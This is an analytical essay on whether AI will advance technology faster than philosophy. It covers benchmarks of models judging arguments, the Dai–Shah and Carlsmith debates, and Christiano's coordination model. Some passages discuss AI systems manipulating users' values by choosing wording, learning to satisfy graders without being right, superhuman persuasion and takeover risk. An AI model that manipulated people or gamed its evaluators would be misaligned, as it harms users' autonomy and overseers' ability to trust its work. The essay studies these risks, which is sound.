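Dai expected AI to speed up technology much more than philosophy. Shah said he had probably agreed with this in the past, but only because he had confused it with the claim that technology advances faster than philosophy. That claim may well be true even without AI. Dai needed the stronger claim that AI will make the gap grow faster than it otherwise would.

Suppose technology advances by 10 units a year and philosophy by 1. After ten years, technology has advanced by 100 units and philosophy by 10. If AI makes both ten times as fast, the same progress takes one year, and philosophy is as advanced when each new technology arrives as it would have been without AI. If AI makes technology ten times as fast but philosophy only twice as fast, philosophy advances by only 2 units in the time technology advances by 100.

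Shah doubted that AI's effect would be so uneven. He expected that if advanced AI came soon, its strengths and weaknesses would resemble those of humans, because developers were producing AI systems, such as the early language model GPT-2, in a way that resembled how humans came about. Such an AI would be worse at philosophy than at engineering, but only in the way that people are. He thought philosophy might even gain more than engineering, because animals have some capacity for technology and none for philosophy. This suggests that humans are only just capable of philosophy and that a better mind could improve on them a lot. Shah called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong. He also pointed out that a lot of philosophical writing is easy to get online, whereas much of science requires slow experiments.

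Dai replied that scientists and engineers have written far more than philosophers, probably at least ten times as much. More importantly, their work can be tested against the world. If an AI has a bad theory of aerodynamics, the aeroplanes it designs won't fly, so developers can train it hard on engineering and find its mistakes with a few experiments. They have no such test for a bad theory of population ethics. Dai also expected developers to spend more on technical ability because customers pay more for it. The gap between technical and philosophical ability might then be even wider in AIs than in people.

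Shah accepted the point about experiments, at least where developers train AIs directly on results. He didn't think the larger volume of scientific writing showed that AI would favour technology, since people already put more effort into technology than into philosophy.

Dai also conceded that AIs might develop philosophical ability for the same reasons humans did, though nobody understands those reasons. But if they didn't, people would find out only once they had human-level AI, and it was unclear what they could do then. Even if AIs seemed to be helping, people who didn't understand philosophical reasoning couldn't tell whether the AIs were leading them astray. Shah called this a strong argument for Dai's position. He remained optimistic but admitted that he had no good arguments for his optimism, and he removed the optimistic remark from a newsletter he was preparing.

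Shah was right that training on huge amounts of human writing would produce AIs that can discuss philosophy. Dai's question about how anyone could tell good philosophy from bad is harder to answer.

### Why a proof is easier to check

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. This makes even an unreliable mathematician useful. If an AI writes 1,000 proofs and only 10 are correct, the checker rejects the other 990.

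Now suppose the AI writes 1,000 philosophical arguments, again with 10 good ones, and a careful reader accepts 90 per cent of the good arguments and 20 per cent of the bad ones. She will accept 9 good arguments and 198 bad ones, so about 96 per cent of what she accepts will be wrong. If developers then train the AI to write arguments she accepts, it will learn whatever convinces her, which can be many things besides being right.

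A formal proof also can't show that the formal statement means what people intended. Lean could verify that only the Nash bargaining solution meets a certain list of conditions, but not that a fair bargain has to meet them. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question "conceptual" if no agreed method can settle it, but think people can still make progress on such questions by debating arguments. Many practical questions are partly conceptual. For example, people designing a voting system can use logic to check whether several requirements contradict one another, but not to decide which requirements the system ought to meet.

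AI research can sometimes make part of a philosophical question testable. A commenter on Dai's post mentioned the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma against one another. The tournaments showed which strategies did well against which opponents, but not whether it is rational to cooperate with a copy of yourself. Another commenter thought that examples like this mainly bring existing ideas to more people's attention.

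Cooper and colleagues tried to avoid the checking problem by rating arguments instead of conclusions. Few of the big debates in philosophy have ended, but both sides usually recognise which arguments are important. For example, people may never agree on whether utilitarianism is true, but they can agree that an objection about infinite populations is nearly irrelevant to someone who has defended utilitarianism only for finite ones.

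### How well language models judge arguments

Many earlier philosophy tests asked models what a particular theory recommends, or which of two views they favour. But a model can explain what causal decision theory recommends without being able to judge whether the theory is right. Cooper and colleagues instead collected 951 critiques of short argumentative texts on subjects such as decision theory, ethics, AI safety and the philosophy of mind. Experts rated each critique on criteria including how central its target was to the text, how much it weakened that target and whether its claims were correct. Language models then rated the same critiques.

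One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers consider impossible. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia thinks Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is plausible but mistaken, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who thinks she is always wrong can accept it. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it "devastating". A better critique is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, since anyone who accepts that all her beliefs are true has to accept her moral beliefs. The experts gave the better critique between 0.95 and 1.

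Cooper and colleagues scored the models on pairs of critiques of the same text. A model received no penalty if it ranked a pair in the same order as the main human rater. If it got the order wrong, the penalty was the difference between her two scores, so misordering a terrible critique and an excellent one brought a much larger penalty than misordering two similar ones.

| Model | Date of version | Average loss |
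|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 0.173 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.148 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.146 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.122 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0.099 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.080 |

In early 2024 one of the best models did only slightly better than random guessing. Eighteen months later, GPT-5's loss was less than half that of random guessing. Current models presumably do better. The trend supports Shah, because the models that were better in general were also better at judging philosophical arguments.

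Another result fits Dai's expectations better. Cooper and colleagues tested several models with and without "thinking", the long written reasoning that has greatly improved results in mathematics and programming. Thinking made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's loss fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers mainly train thinking on problems with checkable answers, and that the benefits don't carry over to philosophy. If so, one of the main sources of recent AI progress does little to make models better at philosophy. But the evidence is mixed, since several of the highest-scoring models, including GPT-5, are reasoning models.

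The scores measure agreement with one person, Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques. A model could also do well by recognising style, because the long critiques that the researchers wrote were almost always strong and the ones that models wrote were disproportionately weak. Judging a paragraph of criticism is also much easier than thinking of a new theory of fairness.

### When philosophers can't see who wrote the answer

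*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared AI answers with those of philosophy professors in three successive years. First, 16 raters, many of them students, submitted questions they thought would best distinguish humans from AI. Eleven professors each answered one question, and a language model answered all of them. The raters then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as rigour, depth and originality, without knowing who had written them.

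In 2023, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.85 and the professors averaged 3.45. In 2024, GPT-4 nearly matched the professors, with 3.75 to their 3.82. In 2025, GPT-4.5 averaged 4.35 to the professors' 3.91 and scored higher on all six qualities, including originality (3.8 to 3.6).

In interviews, the same raters became more convinced over the three years that AI can't really do philosophy. Prejudice could explain this, since they preferred the AI's answers when they didn't know which ones were the AI's. But the interviews also covered how models respond to objections, which the ratings of single written answers didn't test. One participant attacked a model's argument about free will and found that the model repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory.

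The study was small, and Meng and colleagues described their statistical analysis as unfinished. The professors may not have tried very hard, since participants received only 40 yuan a year. So the result shows that GPT-4.5 could write short answers that philosophy students and scholars liked better than the professors' answers, but not that it was a better philosopher than a professor.

Pleasing readers is a fairly easy test of an AI's philosophical ability. *From Text to Discovery* (2026) describes an early study in which experts tried to tell GPT-3's texts from those of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They did better than chance but less well than expected. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), laypeople considered GPT-4's ethical advice highly trustworthy. Training in philosophy seems to make people harder to please. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026),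 an expert, a group of students and several AIs assessed the same counterarguments, and the expert was the strictest about logic.

A model can also predict what philosophers think without being able to improve on it. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) had a language model simulate a population of philosophers of science and respond to 30 statements about their subject. Its average level of agreement with each statement differed from that of real philosophers by only 8.9 per cent. Such predictions could help an AI that defers to people, but not when those people are divided or wrong.

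*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) tests models harder by having them reason about a dilemma and then answer critical questions about their reasoning. Two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judge whether the claims are believable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion, and the researchers review the cases where the two disagree. Reviewing only those cases saves a lot of work, but it misses any bad argument that both judges find convincing. Opus 4's verdict on Aunt Dahlia shows how easily a model can be convinced.

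Philosophers already find AI models helpful. William MacAskill and interviewer Rob Wiblin have discussed how "absurdly useful" ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy. But a philosopher who uses a model to find objections still decides which ones are good, and an AI that has to act on a short deadline may have nobody to do that for it.

### Using each generation to grade the next

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog rates current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates. The post puts the chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions at perhaps 60 per cent. It argues that even if AIs don't reach the right answers, they will probably get closer than people do.

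Part of the argument is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection didn't reward our ancestors for solving philosophical puzzles, but it gave them a general ability to reason, and they gained some philosophical knowledge as a result. Training an AI to be generally intelligent might have the same side effect. Bentham's Bulldog gives Sleeping Beauty as an example, claiming to know that the sleeper should give heads a probability of one third when she wakes. Dai uses the same puzzle as an example of how philosophers fail to agree. Many people are just as sure that the answer is one half, so at least one side has reached a wrong answer despite having a general ability to reason.

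The post proposes improving AIs' philosophical ability in stages. Recognising good philosophy is usually easier than producing it, so human philosophers could grade AIs and help make them slightly better philosophers than any human. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would reward good reasoning, not agreement with their own views. If several AIs produced by separate runs of this process reached the same conclusion, people could have more confidence in it.

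The ladder works only if the graders' mistakes don't build up. If human philosophers slightly overvalue elegant arguments, the first AIs will learn to do the same, and may teach the next generation to overvalue them more. Comparing ladders might not reveal this, because AIs that learned from the same books and the same kind of graders could share the same faults. Forethought reports that Fin Moorhouse, in a podcast on these proposals, doubted that repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to. The speakers also raised the danger that people would reject moral conclusions they found weird and lock in something mediocre.

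Bentham's Bulldog thinks a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman is arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. For example, one might trust intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple general principles. The AIs would all work on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, and people would then ask the best performers philosophical questions.

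This is a sensible way to rule out bad reasoners, but it may leave several reasoners who disagree about the very questions people want answered. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs with identical records on checkable tasks but different attitudes to uncertainty. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning in checkable subjects might not be enough, and that in ethics an AI may also need to start from the right intuitions.

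### Looking for a definition of philosophy

AIs might make more progress in philosophy if somebody could define success. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, a prize-winning entry in an essay competition on automating philosophy and wisdom, Ruthenis considers the lack of a workable definition the main obstacle. Ruthenis suggests that philosophical reasoning is, at its core, the discovery of new concepts that divide a subject into parts people can study separately. Philosophers did this for physics and psychology, which then became separate fields.

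Let $L_1,\dots,L_n$ be detailed facts about something, such as the motion of each small patch of a spinning gear. A good high-level description *H* makes these facts approximately independent of one another:

$$P(L_1,\dots,L_n\mid H)\approx P(L_1\mid H)\cdots P(L_n\mid H).$$

Watching one patch of the gear move tells you a lot about how the others will move, but almost nothing more once you know the gear's speed, material and so on. Finding *H* is the philosophical part, and using it to make predictions is ordinary science. A good *H* should also work for other examples of the same kind. Phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought was released in burning, did not meet this standard, because to fit the experiments they had to give it positive weight in some materials and negative weight in metals.

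This would make some philosophy checkable. An AI could propose new concepts for describing how neural networks work, for example, and people could test whether the concepts carried over to other networks. It is much less clear how the definition applies to ethics. Concepts that describe people's moral behaviour perfectly might still not settle whether an AI should fill a galaxy with happy people.

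### Teaching AIs to do philosophy our way

Some philosophical questions may have no objectively correct answer. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) argues that in such cases AIs should do philosophy in the way people would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who was writing in a personal capacity, sees philosophy largely as extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, people learn what "honest" means from everyday life, but an AI will have to apply the word in situations nobody has been in.

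Carlsmith separates an AI's ability to do this kind of philosophy from its disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the ability by default, since an AI that is better than humans at everything will also be better at human philosophy. His main concern is that such an AI might know exactly how people would extend a concept but extend it differently. He still thinks the ability may be worth working on, because people could need it in earlier, weaker systems.

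He also thinks people exaggerate how much philosophy alignment requires. An AI doesn't need a sophisticated theory to know that it shouldn't kill everyone or copy itself out of the company's control. People get philosophical questions wrong all the time without disaster. They don't need to answer the big questions now, or even know how they eventually will, as long as they take the next few steps well.

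Still, he suspects that philosophy is harder to teach than other subjects that lack quick feedback. You can't check a forecast about 2040 today, but you can check how well the same method worked on older or shorter-range forecasts. In ethics, you can see what people came to agree on but not whether they were right.

He first proposes collecting examples of excellent philosophical reasoning for AIs to learn from. He especially wants examples of people working out what to do in a real situation, because academic papers rarely contain them. He also wants researchers to let AIs reflect on their own values, and perhaps change them, in a safely contained setting, to see which values they end up with. Experts would evaluate the results, and AIs would help them judge work beyond their own ability and inspect how the AIs produced it.

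Dai responded in the comments under *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that this understated the difficulties. Human experts are slow and expensive graders, and he doesn't think their judgement would stay reliable against an AI that is extremely good at satisfying graders. AIs might also seem competent at philosophy while lacking some important part of it. If people discovered this only after AIs had overtaken them in most other areas, it would probably be too late to stop.

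Dai also asked whose philosophy the AIs should learn. Philosophers disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers could train AIs in their own tradition, which would impose it on everyone else, or try to reproduce the whole range of human traditions, including their mistakes. He finds neither option acceptable. Carlsmith had treated this as a version of the familiar question of whom an AI should be aligned with, and didn't try to settle it.

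Carlsmith described philosophers as typically going back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases until the two fit together, a method they call reflective equilibrium. Another commenter thought it might be a mistake to build this method into the definition of human-like philosophy, and listed academic critics of it. So people would have to take sides in a philosophical dispute to decide what to teach the AIs.

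Dai later added that he saw one narrow way out, which was that AIs that were bad at philosophy might realise this, understand the danger and support a pause. He expects AIs to lack this strategic understanding by default too, but thinks this lack might be somewhat easier to fix than bad philosophy. His 2026 interview with Forethought covered, among other topics, whether the wisdom of the most advanced AIs must lag behind their skill at programming, mathematics and science.

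### Questions that change the answer

Carlsmith expects that AIs unsure about a philosophical issue can often ask people what they want. Dai and Shah had already disagreed about whether this is safe, because a question can change what someone values before they answer it.

Carlsmith points out that an AI may be able to tell that a person's answer would depend on how it asks the question. Suppose a treatment could permanently remove a user's capacity for jealousy, and her AI is trying to find out whether she would approve. It predicts that, given the same facts, she will say yes if it begins with the friendships that jealousy has cost her, and no if it begins with what jealousy has taught her about whom she loves. The AI has to begin with one or the other, so its choice will determine her answer. If it asks which she would like to hear first, the wording of that question may also influence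 her.

The AI could toss a coin, which would stop it from steering her, but her answer would then depend on the coin and wouldn't reveal what she values. It could instead give her both accounts, in both orders, and let her think for a month. That is probably the best it can do, and it might work well for a patient person with one decision to make. It is less practical for an AI that has to make thousands of decisions a day, some of which nobody could explain to her in a month.

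In reply to Dai, Shah said he thought overseers who cared about philosophy would also worry about having their values corrupted, since many people already do, and could tell the AI to hold back risky questions. He also suggested that the problem had little to do with AI, because a question that would corrupt someone would presumably corrupt them if they thought of it themselves. But people seldom have to deal with someone who can predict their response to every possible wording. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to have far more of this power over people than parents have over children or advertisers over customers.

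Shah was much less sure about cases where someone deliberately uses an AI to manipulate other people's values. He saw this mainly as a problem of incentives, and wanted policy researchers to find out who would have an incentive to do it and how to change that incentive. Dai thought people should work on technical defences at the same time.

One of Dai's suggestions was to repair the damage afterwards. An AI could work out what idealised versions of its users would have wanted and, once powerful enough, bring the real users back to those values, perhaps through superhuman persuasion. This might save a lot of value, but users who were content with their new values would have good reason to see it as manipulation. Shah thought people could develop such a method later, with a corrigible AI's help. Dai wanted to start early because any corruption that happened before the AI adopted the method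 would probably be permanent.

Carlsmith's plan is to build AIs that don't go rogue and use them to prepare for the harder philosophical questions, such as how to govern space. He worries that people will have to deal with manipulation sooner, because the AIs helping with this preparation will already be able to manipulate the people they work with. A rule that no AI may choose its wording according to the response it expects would help a little, and people could adopt it without a theory of manipulation. But a good teacher also chooses words according to how the student will respond, so a strict version of the rule would forbid some of the best explanations.

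## What the claim implies for research priorities

People who agree that AIs will face philosophical questions before anyone has answered them can still disagree about what to work on. In 2017 Christiano thought accepting Dai's claim about foresight should hardly change anyone's priorities. He supported this with a crude numerical model, the closest either of them came to quantifying their disagreement.

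### Christiano's model

Let $P_1$ be the chance that the main actors coordinate before anyone builds AI that would be catastrophic if it weren't aligned. Let $P_2$ be the chance that they coordinate before the next fatal hurdle after that, which could be a destructive technology or a philosophical mistake. Christiano assumed that once they coordinate, they are safe from all such hurdles.

If no hurdle comes after AI, solving alignment saves the future whenever people would have failed to coordinate in time, so it is worth $1-P_1$. If there is a later hurdle, solving alignment helps only if people coordinate after AI arrives and before they reach that hurdle, so it is worth $P_2-P_1$. Christiano claimed that

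$$P_2-P_1\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}(1-P_1).$$

This means that if alignment got people past the first catastrophe, they would have at least an even chance of coordinating before the next one, even though they had failed to coordinate before powerful AI. Later hurdles could then reduce the value of alignment work by at most half.

Suppose $P_1$ is 0.2, so that alignment would be worth 0.8 if there were no later hurdles. With those hurdles, it is worth half as much (0.4) if $P_2$ is 0.6, and one eighth as much (0.1) if $P_2$ is 0.3. These fractions equal the chance of coordinating after AI in each case.

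Dai thought that one half "seems really high". If AI speeds up coordination and destructive technology equally, it doesn't change which comes first, so anyone who thought before AI that destructive technology would come first should still think so.

Christiano's claim can be checked against his later estimates, published in 2023 and reproduced in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*. He gave a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover and a 9 per cent chance that most people would die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, when AI arrived or soon afterwards. He gave another 15 per cent to people ruining their future in some other way, for example by driving themselves crazy or making unwise commitments. On these figures, if AIs don't take over, people will still ruin things about 31 per cent of the time (24 cases out of 78). Avoiding a takeover therefore keeps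 about 69 per cent of its value, which is more than half.

The estimates cover only the ten years after powerful AI arrives, and Christiano warned that his numbers vary from day to day. Still, 15 per cent is about two-thirds of the risk he gave to a takeover. One reader suggested this smaller risk could be a great opportunity to reduce risk, since far fewer people work on it. Another thought it would be harder to influence, because people would already have had a huge amount of superhuman help by then.

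### Adding philosophical work

Christiano's model shows how much of the value of alignment work remains, but it doesn't compare that work with philosophy. The following extension, which neither Christiano nor Dai made, adds that comparison.

Let *q* be the chance that people solve alignment in time, *h* the chance that a fatal philosophical hurdle follows, and *c* the chance that people coordinate after AI but before that hurdle. The chance of a good outcome is then

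$$P_1+(1-P_1)\,q\,[1-h(1-c)].$$

People need to solve alignment unless they coordinate before dangerous AI arrives. Even if they solve it, they fail if there is a hurdle and they don't coordinate before reaching it. The table shows how much the chance of a good outcome rises when one of the four figures improves by 0.1. In both cases $P_1$ is 0.2 and *q* is 0.5.

| Improvement of 0.1 | Milder case: *h* = 0.3, *c* = 0.5 | Harsher case: *h* = 0.8, *c* = 0.125 |
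|---|---|---|
| Coordination before AI ($P_1$ rises) | 0.058 | 0.085 |
| Alignment (*q* rises) | 0.068 | 0.024 |
| Fewer philosophical hurdles (*h* falls) | 0.020 | 0.035 |
| Coordination after AI (*c* rises) | 0.012 | 0.032 |

In the milder case, improving alignment does more than three times as much good as removing hurdles. In the harsher case, removing hurdles does more good, because even if alignment is solved, a later hurdle usually leads to ruin.

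In general, the improvement in alignment is worth more whenever

$$(q+h)(1-c)<1.$$

If *c* is at least one half, the left side cannot exceed 1, because *q* and *h* are probabilities and add up to 2 at most. So if Christiano is right about later coordination, improving alignment is always at least as good as an equal improvement in philosophy, however likely the hurdles are. If *c* is one eighth, improving philosophy is better only when *q* and *h* add up to more than about 1.14. If alignment has a 10 per cent chance, the sum stays below that even when a hurdle is certain. Pessimism about alignment is therefore a reason to put less weight on philosophy, since people have to survive AI to reach the later hurdles.

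Dai has been pessimistic about both. Under the more pessimistic figures, coordination before AI is worth more than twice as much as fewer hurdles. This is consistent with his current preference for a pause over direct work on philosophy.

Christiano also argued that philosophical hurdles would add little to the dangers people already face from destructive technologies. If such a technology has a 90 per cent chance of appearing, and the other figures are those of the milder case, the chance of at least one hurdle, technological or philosophical, is 93 per cent. If a single agreement deals with both kinds, removing every philosophical hurdle raises the chance of a good outcome by only 0.006. But Dai thought that unaligned AIs would help to prevent a destructive technology but not to enforce a wait for philosophy. If the two kinds of hurdle need separate agreements, each with an independent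 one-half chance of success, removing the philosophical ones raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.033. Christiano's argument therefore depends heavily on one agreement being enough.

### What an improvement costs

The table compares equal improvements, but they may take very different amounts of work. Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment and doubling their number would raise *q* by 0.1. Suppose also that 50 people work on the philosophical problems and doubling their number would cut *h* by 0.02. In the milder case, each new alignment researcher would add 68 millionths to the chance of a good outcome, and each new philosopher would add 80 millionths. If doubling the number of philosophers cut *h* by only 0.01, each new philosopher would add 40 millionths, and it would be better to add alignment researchers.

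These figures are invented, but in 2025 Toby Ord guessed that perhaps 50 philosophers engage with AI safety or effective altruism (a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good). Most of them don't spend all their time on these problems. A field this small can easily be worth joining even if alignment matters more overall. That depends on whether extra people would make progress, and Christiano and Dai had little evidence about this.

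A project can also affect several of the figures. Christiano hoped that if a line of AI research proved impossible to make safe, demonstrating this would help persuade researchers to restrict it, so even failed alignment work might improve coordination. Philosophical work might improve alignment if building a corrigible AI requires a clearer idea of what corrigibility is.

The extended model also treats every outcome as wholly good or wholly bad, so it can't represent a mistake that loses a tenth of the future's potential value. Christiano expected philosophical mistakes to do modest damage on average, so he could reasonably reject both values of *h* in the table as too high.

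### When to do the work

The value of research also depends on when people do it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help against it. Someone who spends a decade on one part of AI safety may learn that another part mattered more, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway.

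For example, in the theory of self-modifying agents, MIRI's researchers worked carefully on how an agent could trust a successor's proofs, but companies now have more trouble finding out what a new model values.

Ord thought that some work is nevertheless worth more if people do it early. Looking for a better direction is more useful before they have gone far in the wrong one. Training is useful for longer if it comes at the start of a career. An hour of early recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Finally, some research has to happen in stages, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are.

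He guessed that specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, while work on growth or on finding a better direction might be worth ten times as much. But he acknowledged that some early research on specific problems could show whether a risk was real, or give a new field enough academic credibility to attract many more people.

Philosophy probably has to happen in more stages than most research. Someone proposes a theory, others find objections, and the replies lead to new theories that nobody could have criticised earlier. If a question needs ten such rounds and each takes a year, hiring a hundred more philosophers won't settle it in two years. This is a reason to start early on metaphilosophy, which Dai expects to take decades. Ord was less sure about this factor than the others, because the business examples he knew suggested a lead time of at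 most a couple of years.

When he wrote, the median respondent in a survey of experts gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, and the median among leading AI researchers was 2050. He recommended emphasising direction, skills and growth for about a decade, and specific research after that. The decade ended in 2024, so by his reasoning specific research should now get a larger share of the effort. Ord has since argued in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that this matters especially for how people divide the work. If powerful AI might arrive in three years or in thirty, some people can prepare for the first questions it will raise while others start on those that will take longer to answer.

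### What later AI can take over

An obvious reason not to work on philosophy now is that AIs may soon do it better. If superintelligent AI is misaligned, it will take over and the other problems won't matter, and if it is aligned, people can ask it for the answers. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) finds this argument partly right. For example, there is little point in spending much more on searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon make the search far faster.

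But people can't leave a problem to superintelligence if the problem arises before superintelligence does. Forethought expects that AI may be able to disrupt public reasoning before anyone can use AI to prevent this, and that people might seize power with the help of AIs much weaker than superintelligence. If they did, they would then control the superintelligence that was supposed to solve these problems.

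Sometimes the chance to deal with a problem comes before the problem itself. People may soon reach new agreements about the use of outer space, and the last major one has lasted nearly sixty years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and political leaders need time to learn about a subject. Countries may also be willing to agree to share the benefits of AI only while they don't know which of them will be ahead.

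By these tests, many philosophical questions can wait. Population ethics could have enormous consequences for how people use distant galaxies, but its questions don't need answers until someone starts to settle those galaxies. Forethought suggests an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a while or without wide approval. This would preserve the chance to answer the questions later, and diplomats could start work on the agreement without knowing any population ethics.

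Other questions will come up as soon as people give AIs real authority. Suppose developers tell an AI to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. The developers have to decide how sure the AI must be before it refuses, and they can't wait for a complete theory of political authority. The account of what each party would have done without a safe Pareto improvement also belongs in this group, because AIs need it before they settle on their demands.

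It is harder to decide when to work on manipulation. Forethought expects technology for shaping people's preferences to come late and sees limited value in preparing for it now, but it lists damage to public reasoning among the early problems. An AI that persuades millions of people to want something new is both shaping preferences and damaging public reasoning, so at least some of the philosophical work on manipulation probably needs to be done early.

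Some problems may need to be solved before later AIs can help, but take people too long to solve in time. *Wei Dai's Shortform* gives two possible examples. Defending people against manipulation by AI may require metaphilosophy, and treating AIs well may require an understanding of consciousness. Dai worries that a movement to solve such problems will make people overconfident unless it admits from the start that the problems may not be solvable without a very long pause.

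Sorting problems in this way also requires knowing what they are, and Forethought accepts that people often won't. It asks readers to imagine a century of intellectual progress squeezed into the years from 1925 to 1935, and argues that even someone trying hard in 1925 couldn't have come close to predicting many of the new ideas. It concludes that people should improve decision-making in general, because this would also help with unforeseen problems.

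### Problems that decision-makers can't see

Finding a problem before its deadline isn't much use if company leaders and policymakers don't understand it. Dai calls a safety problem "legible" if they can recognise and understand it, and "illegible" if they can't. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, he assumed that they probably won't deploy an AI while a legible problem looks unsolved.

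Dai thought that working on "legible" problems, the ones leaders already know about, could have low or even negative value, and that making an illegible problem legible was almost as good as solving it. Suppose leaders know about one problem that researchers will solve by 2030, but not about another that will take until 2035. Leaders will then deploy AI in 2030 with the second problem unsolved. If more researchers join and solve the first problem by 2028, leaders will deploy in 2028, which leaves two years less for the second. But if someone explains the second problem well enough, leaders will wait until 2035.

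A commenter doubted that leaders would wait. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Even Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for new models doesn't require any problem to be solved. If leaders will deploy in 2028 whatever happens, solving the first problem by then does a lot of good.

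Dai also discussed an older defence of work on legible problems, which he attributed to Christiano. People may need to align today's models before they can learn to align much cleverer ones, so they learn how to approach the less legible problem by working on the legible one. This seems right for much of alignment research, but it doesn't obviously apply to bargaining or population ethics. Dai responded by asking whether there were even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

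The commenter who doubted that leaders would wait also thought people could put off most philosophical problems until they had a corrigible AI to help, but conceded that it would be difficult to settle who gets to correct it. Even if philosophers gave the AI the right answers, the public might press for changes that made its answers wrong.

The argument about legibility is strongest when leaders are cautious but don't know the risks, and it weakens the more willing they are to go ahead despite knowing them. Explaining hidden problems is worthwhile either way, because it may also persuade people to use later AIs to solve them. The claim that solving visible problems does harm requires much more confidence that leaders will wait until those problems are solved.

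### Why so few people do it

In October 2025 Dai asked Ord why he was studying trends in AI capabilities, which many people without philosophical training could do, instead of philosophical problems in AI safety. Ord replied that he split his research time about equally between the two. He suspected the philosophical work was generally more important, but said it was harder to show progress on it or even to know he was on the right path.

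Studying AI trends also drew more responses from readers, and their objections often led him to his next piece. His job required him to produce research that a fair number of people found useful. He thought demand for research was a poor guide to its importance, but he couldn't ignore it.

Ord said that most academic philosophers have never heard of these problems and wouldn't leave their own subjects if they had. Those who know about AI risk may not think the problems on Dai's list are the best use of their time. They also lack convincing signs that AI researchers want the work or would use it. An author would probably have to meet the right people and persuade them to take the work seriously before it affected how companies deploy AI.

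Dai found this alarming. He compared it to building a particle collider with engineers and no physicists, except that philosophy doesn't even have a settled body of knowledge for the engineers to learn. He may have underestimated how many philosophers companies employ, since another participant knew of at least a few working on alignment at Anthropic.

That participant was a philosopher who had considered working on Dai's questions but decided against it. Understanding any one of them well would mean studying at least ten papers, and a serious attempt at an answer would probably need a book. Other philosophers would then reject it because they started from different intuitions. Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of his time, spent decades trying to settle the foundations of ethics in *On What Matters*, and few of his colleagues were convinced. In population ethics, there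 are proofs that every possible theory has some unattractive consequence.

The philosopher hoped that corrigible AIs would help by mapping the arguments on each question and all the replies to them. Dai expects people to draw different conclusions from the same map. But the philosopher's account still explains why someone might agree that these problems are extremely important and yet work on something else.

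### Comparing the options

The options below differ in which of the model's figures they would mainly improve and whether they would help with problems nobody has listed.

| Option | What it would mainly improve | Help with unlisted problems | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on particular problems | Lower *h* | Little, unless the answer happens to carry over | Nobody may use the answer |
| Metaphilosophy | Lower *h* | A lot, if it succeeds | It may be too broad or too slow |
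| AI tools for reasoning | Lower *h*, higher *c* | Some | They may persuade without being right |
| Coordination | Higher $P_1$ and *c* | A lot, if agreements cover irreversible steps | Rivals may gain by cheating |
| Slowing down | Higher $P_1$ and *q*, lower *h* | Some, if people use the time to look | It may not last long enough |

Work on a particular problem looks most worthwhile when the problem will arise early and someone needs the answer. A company writing rules for how its AI should handle conflicting orders will have to adopt some answer, so a philosopher can improve the rules without convincing the whole profession. No one yet has a similar need for work on how to value distant galaxies.

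One objection to metaphilosophy is that nobody can tell where to begin. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* called the concept "so hopelessly broad" that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem ends up doing it. In a separate discussion, another critic accepted that some people should work on metaphilosophy, but thought they should aim for much less than a method that solves everything. This critic also worried that people would use an impossible goal to justify policies that demand large sacrifices, such as a pause, without showing why the goal had to be reached.

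Someone replied that narrowing the subject too soon would lead researchers back to the assumptions they were trying to escape, and that at least one person should work on it full-time in case everyone else was wrong. This request is modest and easy to justify because so few people work in the field. Moving a large share of alignment researchers into metaphilosophy before anyone has a plausible plan would be much harder to justify. A few narrower projects could show whether more people would help. For example, researchers could study which kinds of philosophical argument experts still accept after several rounds of objections, and whether an AI can predict this.

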